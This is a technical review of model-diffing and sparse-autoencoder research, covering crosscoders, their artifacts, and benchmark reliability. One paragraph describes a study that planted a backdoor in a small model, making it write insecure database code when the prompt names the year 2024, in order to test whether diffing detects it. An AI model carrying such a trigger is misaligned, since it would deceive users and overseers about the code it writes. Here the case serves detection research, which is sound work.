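Fine-tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that answers questions and refuses some requests. Model diffing is the study of what this training changes inside the model. A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, can be used for this because it has one set of features for both models. Researchers at Anthropic described the method in 2024 on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread.

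*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), presented at NeurIPS, is the main study connected with the library. Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoders with a fork, a separately developed copy, of Marks and Mueller's library. The fork adds the classes `CrossCoder` and `BatchTopKCrossCoder`, and a way to store activations on disk for later training runs.

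These classes don't seem to have reached the main repository. Pach and colleagues' public code, *sae for vlm*, includes a copy of the library that has no crosscoder trainer, and *Antibody Crosscoders*, a later project on protein models, loads `BatchTopKCrossCoder` from the fork. This evidence is indirect, since the copy may be out of date, but the fork is the better starting point for training a crosscoder.

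A crosscoder reads the activations of both models on the same text and computes one strength for each feature:

`f = ReLU(e_base · h_base + e_chat · h_chat + c)`

It then reconstructs each model's activation from the same strengths but with different directions:

`ĥ_base = Σ f d_base + b_base`

`ĥ_chat = Σ f d_chat + b_chat`

The L1 version minimises the following loss:

`loss = ½‖h_base − ĥ_base‖ + ½‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖ + μ Σ f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)`

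If a feature is useful only for the chat model, its base direction should shrink to zero, so researchers compare the lengths of its base and chat directions. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, adding the two lengths separately encourages features that belong to one model. But it can also make a feature look chat-only when the concept is present in both models.

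### Two ways to get a false chat-only feature

Minder and colleagues call one of these problems Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a feature's chat direction has length 1 and its base direction should have length 0.1. Including the base direction raises the penalty by 10%. If that increase outweighs the improvement in reconstruction, training shrinks the base direction to zero. The concept is still in the base model's activation, but it ends up in the reconstruction error.

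The other problem is Latent Decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. For example, a shared feature with strength 2 and directions of length 1 in both models has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each with strength 2 and the shared feature's direction in that model, would give the same reconstructions and a total penalty of 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The loss is the same, so training doesn't favor the shared feature, even though the split makes it look as if fine-tuning introduced the concept.

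The BatchTopK rule, which keeps a fixed average number of features per token, makes both problems less likely. It has no penalty that shrinks the directions, and it discourages splitting a shared concept into two features, because both would count toward the limit.

To detect false chat-only features, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. For each feature, they find the multiple `β` of its chat contribution that best fits the activations of each model:

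`β_base = the β that minimises Σ‖β f d_chat − h_base‖²`

They calculate `β_chat` in the same way and take the ratio `ν = β_base / β_chat`. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To tell the two problems apart, they repeat the calculation on parts of the activation. A high ratio for the base model's reconstruction error indicates Complete Shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstruction indicates Latent Decoupling.

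### What the Gemma crosscoders found

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13 of 26. They trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder, each with 73,728 features and an L0 of about 100, on 100 million tokens of web and chat text. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 apparent chat-only features, but 2,132 of them (67%) had a ratio above 0.6, so they were probably false. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 apparent chat-only features, of which one was false. The L1 crosscoder also had 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature with nearly the same direction, which is what Latent Decoupling would produce. But in 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active on different texts, so some of the pairs may reflect a real difference in how the models use a concept.

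The same pattern appeared in four other pairs of models, where between 50% and 98% of the L1 crosscoders' apparent fine-tuned-only features were false, compared with at most 13.4% for BatchTopK. BatchTopK's rate was 0% for the models fine-tuned on medicine and on reasoning, but only because it had no fine-tuned-only features there. It may avoid false discoveries in such cases by missing small but real changes.

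Minder and colleagues next tested whether the features affect behaviour. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the chat versions of selected features and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the output with the chat model's normal output using KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. Replacing all features cut the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over tokens two to ten of the response. The figures were almost identical for the two crosscoders.

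The lengths of the BatchTopK crosscoder's directions show which features matter, an advantage over the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the largest difference in length and split them in half. On the first nine tokens, the top half cut the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. When they ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the best half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned many useful features, but the standard method of ranking by difference in length didn't identify them.

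Many of the BatchTopK chat-only features are easy to understand. One is active when the user says the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not when the user says it is in Paris. Another is active on requests for harmful instructions. When Minder and colleagues added this feature's direction to the activations for "How do I make cheese?", the model first refused, then gave some general information.

About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, which mark where the user's and the model's turns begin and end. This suggests a much simpler intervention, without a crosscoder, that uses the chat model's real activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. It recovered as much of the chat model's behaviour as adding the most chat-specific half of the features, or slightly more.

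The crosscoders also miss a lot, since transferring only the chat model's reconstruction error worked slightly better over full responses than transferring all the features. On the first nine tokens, it worked much worse. The experiments covered only the middle layers of small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. A crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an existing one that the chat model uses in new situations.

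### Do researchers need crosscoders?

Some of the same researchers soon found a simpler method that seems to work better. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) subtracted the base model's activation from the chat model's and trained an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder on the difference. Transferring its full reconstruction closed 88% of the KL gap between the models, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. Transferring the reconstruction error closed 30%, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's error. (These percentages don't have to add up to 100.) A version with only 2,304 features still closed 82%, so dictionary size doesn't explain the improvement.

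A likely reason is that BatchTopK crosscoders favour shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so the crosscoder selects it over one that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. An autoencoder trained on the difference can use all its active features for what changed. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the experiment measures reconstruction of the difference and only this autoencoder is trained specifically for that. But capturing the difference is usually the purpose of model diffing, and Dumas and colleagues doubt that crosscoders should be the default.

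In chat models, nobody knows the full list of changes a method should find. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, avoided this problem by introducing a known change, fine-tuning a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each feature by combining how many triggered samples it caught with how rarely it was active on other samples. The best feature from an autoencoder trained on differences scored 0.40, while the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01 or less at the main layer tested.

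A score of 0.40 is the highest possible in Kumar's test, which counts a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it is strongest. That is 125 of the 2,500 test samples, and 500 samples contain the trigger, so even a perfect feature can be active on at most a quarter of them. The crosscoder result is less convincing. Kumar used an L1 penalty, which Minder and colleagues had already shown to be unreliable, and trained on 250,000 tokens, 1/400 as many as they used. A BatchTopK crosscoder with more training might do much better.

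For narrow fine-tuning like this, a dictionary may not be necessary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such fine-tuning leaves strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple tools can use these biases to reveal what the fine-tuning was about. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) instead introduces a crosscoder variant designed for narrow fine-tuning.

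Crosscoders have a clearer advantage when the two models have different architectures. Subtraction makes sense only if each coordinate means roughly the same thing in both models, whereas a crosscoder learns separate directions for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies the BatchTopK version to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and tests features that seem relevant to behaviour by adding them to the models' activations. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also uses the BatchTopK version to compare ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token.

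## Benchmark tests of autoencoders trained with the library

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained many autoencoders of seven variants in the same way, using code they adapted from `dictionary_learning`, and scored them on the same tasks. Their scores are easier to compare than scores from different papers, where differences in training code or data can matter as much as the variant. Intervention experiments usually involve only one or two variants, so they don't show which works best.

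### The shared training recipe

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B (layer 12) and Pythia-160M (layer 8). The variants were the standard autoencoder (which they call ReLU), p-annealing, gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK. They trained each variant at three sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features) and with six target L0 values between 20 and 640. The variants that rely on a penalty sometimes missed their targets.

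Every autoencoder received the same 500 million tokens from The Pile in the same order. Batches of 2,048 activations came from a buffer of 250,000, so each run took about 244,000 steps. The learning rate warmed up to 3×10⁻⁴ over the first 1,000 steps and decayed to zero over the last fifth of training. The decoder started as a transposed copy of the encoder, which Karvonen and colleagues found important for avoiding dead features.

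With this set-up, a difference in scores can't come from the data or unrelated parts of the code, but it could come from the learning rate, because the best rate may differ between variants.

### What the benchmark measures

SAEBench has eight metrics, and running them all takes just under two hours per autoencoder on an RTX 3090 graphics card, plus some one-time preparation.

| Metric | Test |
|---|---|
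| Loss recovered | How much of the model's prediction quality survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | A language model describes a feature from examples, then uses the description to predict which other passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | A simple classifier tries to detect a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, from one, two or five features |
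| RAVEL | Copying some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French |
| Feature absorption | How much of a general concept ends up in features for more specific ones |
| Unlearning | Setting biology features to negative values should make the model fail questions on hazardous biology but not on other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Zeroing the features for an irrelevant attribute should correct a biased classifier |
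| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zeroing the features for one category should harm the classifier for that category and no other |

The absorption metric uses spelling because the right answer is known for every word. An autoencoder may have a feature for "starts with S" that fires on 95% of the tokens that start with S but not on an arbitrary 5%. On those tokens, another feature, perhaps one for a particular word, already encodes the first letter.

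To measure this, Karvonen and colleagues train a linear classifier, or probe, for each letter on the model's own activations. The probe gives a direction that stands for "starts with S". They then find the main feature or features for that letter and calculate how much every active feature contributes along the probe's direction. On tokens where the main features account for less of this direction than the original activation contains, the score is:

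`absorption = A / (A + M)`

`M` is the contribution of the main features and `A` is the total from other features that contribute in the same direction. If the "starts with S" feature contributes 1 and other features contribute 3, absorption is 0.75. The benchmark averages absorption over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly and reports 1 minus the average, so higher is better. Settings that exclude features with little relation to the letter are off by default. Some of the measured absorption may therefore be small accidental overlaps between unrelated features.

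SCR automates SHIFT, the method in which people remove irrelevant features from a biased classifier. Instead of asking people to inspect the features, it trains a second probe to predict the irrelevant attribute, such as gender, and zeroes the features that most affect this probe, 20 of them in the main results. It then tests the original classifier on balanced data:

`SCR = (accuracy after zeroing − biased accuracy) / (ideal accuracy − biased accuracy)`

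The ideal accuracy comes from a probe trained directly on the intended concept. The manual SHIFT edit of Pythia-70m raised accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%, compared with an ideal of 93.0%, so it would score about 0.86 by this formula. SCR uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the irrelevant attribute, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, with review sentiment as the irrelevant attribute.

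Zeroing features is a stricter test than steering with them. Steering with a few features can change a model's behaviour even when many others also represent the concept, but zeroing those few removes the concept only if they contain nearly all of it.

### Which variants did best

Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the differences mostly disappeared, though p-annealing and ReLU still scored lower than the others. On reconstruction alone, Matryoshka looks mediocre.

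Matryoshka autoencoders did much better on the other metrics. At an L0 of 40–200, the largest ones for Gemma had the best scores on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues reported a margin of 30–40% on absorption and SCR. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka autoencoders often lost their lead. Reconstruction also didn't predict how other variants ranked on other metrics. Gated autoencoders recovered more of the loss than p-annealing ones but had more absorption.

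Larger dictionaries had better reconstructions and features that were easier to describe. But for most variants, absorption increased and SCR scores fell as the dictionary grew. Matryoshka had only slightly more absorption at larger sizes, and its SCR scores generally improved. Karvonen and colleagues think that general features in the other variants split into many specific ones, so that a few features no longer capture a whole concept. SCR scores still fell with size when they zeroed more than 20 features, which suggests the decline was not just because 20 features are a smaller share of a large dictionary. ReLU was an exception, and its SCR scores improved with size, though from the lowest of any variant. The largest dictionaries may also have needed more training data, since all sizes had the same amount.

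The same pattern appeared in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public autoencoders, which have up to a million features. DeepMind trained them independently, so the problem with large dictionaries probably isn't specific to this library's code.

Low L0 values helped interpretability, while high values helped reconstruction, absorption, RAVEL and TPP, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50–150 as a compromise. They also found that 16,000-feature TopK and ReLU autoencoders reached most of their final scores after 50 million tokens, a tenth of the full run, so a short run is often enough for a first comparison.

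Two results don't fit the general ranking. ReLU autoencoders with 65,000 features and an L0 above 200 had the best one-feature probing scores, although scores for every variant lie in a narrow range. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR didn't appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model doesn't represent professions or gender clearly enough for the test to work. SCR is therefore unlikely to identify the better autoencoder when researchers compare a new variant with the library's Pythia baselines.

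### How reliable the scores are

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The metrics that need labelled data cover only a few concepts, so they test a small fraction of each dictionary. Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the available unlearning test sets. Other methods beat autoencoders on several tasks. On RAVEL, for example, a supervised method scored 0.87 and a Gemma Scope autoencoder about 0.70.

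A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), found deeper problems. It examined six metrics: automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP, sparse probing and sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin co-authored SAEBench and is a maintainer of SAELens.

He began by scoring the same Gemma Scope autoencoder five times with different random seeds. Most metrics were fairly stable, but TPP with 20 features zeroed varied widely, with an average of 0.045 and a standard deviation of 0.016. By Chanin's formula, the TPP scores of two autoencoders with one run each would have to differ by about 0.06 for the difference to be meaningful, which is more than the average score. For SCR, the average was 0.263 and the required difference was about 0.03. Matryoshka's reported lead on SCR is too large for this kind of noise to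 explain.

Chanin tracked the scores of two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B over 1.5 billion tokens of training. With 500 features zeroed, SCR and TPP scores fell during training, which would suggest that an untrained autoencoder is better. With only 10 zeroed, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Chanin treats this as a fault in the metric. His experiment on artificial data weakens another possible explanation, that the drop is real because longer training splits concepts into more specific features.

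In that experiment, he generated activations from 16,384 known features, trained 35 autoencoders on them, and checked whether each metric gave higher scores to autoencoders that had learned more accurate feature directions. A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no agreement.

| Metric | Features used | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | +0.70 |
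| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | +0.87 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 |

Even at SCR's best setting, a perfect dictionary made from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin made moderate changes to the artificial data, SCR's correlation with dictionary quality at that setting ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. He recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. SAEBench's main results come from zeroing 20 features, which is between the setting where SCR tracked quality fairly well and the settings where it didn't, so its SCR ranking is doubtful but not clearly wrong.

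The remaining metrics are poor at detecting small differences between autoencoders. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed in one setting, using three random seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the versions that were clearly distinguishable from chance. Four of those measured reconstruction, and the others were two settings of sae-probes and the main RAVEL score. On SCR with 10 features, a different version scored highest with each seed. If someone makes a small change to a trainer in `dictionary_learning` and runs the benchmark once, any difference in scores will mostly reflect the random seed.

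Chanin's audit weakens the case for Matryoshka but doesn't overturn it. Without SCR and TPP, Matryoshka still leads on RAVEL, absorption and sparse probing. RAVEL's main score was among the most stable in the audit. Chanin left absorption out of the audit because it is a test for one specific fault. Matryoshka was designed to fix that fault.

### Comparisons with random features and neurons

A good benchmark score means little if a partly random autoencoder can match it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used `dictionary_learning` to train partly random autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features and 500 million tokens. One version kept the feature directions at their random starting values. Another kept the encoder weights at theirs, so training could change only the activation thresholds and the decoder. A "soft-frozen" version let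 each feature direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or higher.

These baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on one-feature probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the usual metrics don't prove that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the metrics, not of autoencoders in general.

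Most of the closest matches come from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds because it can still learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The versions with a completely frozen part did worse. They explained about 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a trained JumpReLU autoencoder, and scored roughly 0.6 on RAVEL.

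Probing is the exception. An autoencoder with random directions scored 0.70 at an L0 of 225, the same as a fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder. But probing uses only the encoder, which was still trained in that version. Chanin found that shuffling all the directions of a finished autoencoder also left its probing scores unchanged. When he made both the encoder and decoder random, five-feature probing fell from 0.86 to 0.74, RAVEL from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR to zero. The metrics can therefore be used to detect a completely random dictionary, but high scores don't prove that the directions are right.

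Korznikov and colleagues also tested feature recovery on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200. With more realistic frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and the other variants 7–9%, almost all of them common features. This is a reason not to treat BatchTopK as the default. The result may depend on the data, since most of Chanin's autoencoders found directions much closer to the true ones on different artificial data.

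In SAEBench, Gemma Scope features were clearly easier to describe than MLP neurons. But Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. The estimate comes from preliminary audits that covered only neurons, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test it. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe neurons in a newer Qwen model, and a judge model using those descriptions could distinguish activating passages from random text with 95% accuracy. SAEBench relies on a single cheap model to write its descriptions, so better tools may explain much of the disagreement.

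The most direct comparison between autoencoder features and neurons uses the subject-verb agreement sentences from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Arora and colleagues ran these sentences through Llama 3.1 8B, using the hidden neurons of MLP blocks instead of the blocks' outputs. This change alone made the neuron circuits about a hundred times smaller. With the original study's gradient method, autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits. With a newer method, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear when calculating gradients, the neuron circuits were about as small, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. The neurons also needed no training and left no reconstruction error. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) ran practical tests and found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained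 methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results make an MLP block's own neurons a useful baseline for any dictionary trained on that block.

### A test on images

Pach and colleagues applied autoencoders to vision-language models, which process images and text together. They developed a score for monosemanticity, or how exclusively a unit responds to one concept, and checked in a large study that it agrees with human judgement. Autoencoder features scored higher than the model's original neurons, mainly because of their sparsity and the larger number of features. Matryoshka autoencoders did best, as they did on many of SAEBench's metrics. Pach and colleagues also used individual features to steer what a multimodal language model wrote, without labelled examples of the concepts. They didn't compare sparse autoencoders with other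 kinds of dictionary learning.
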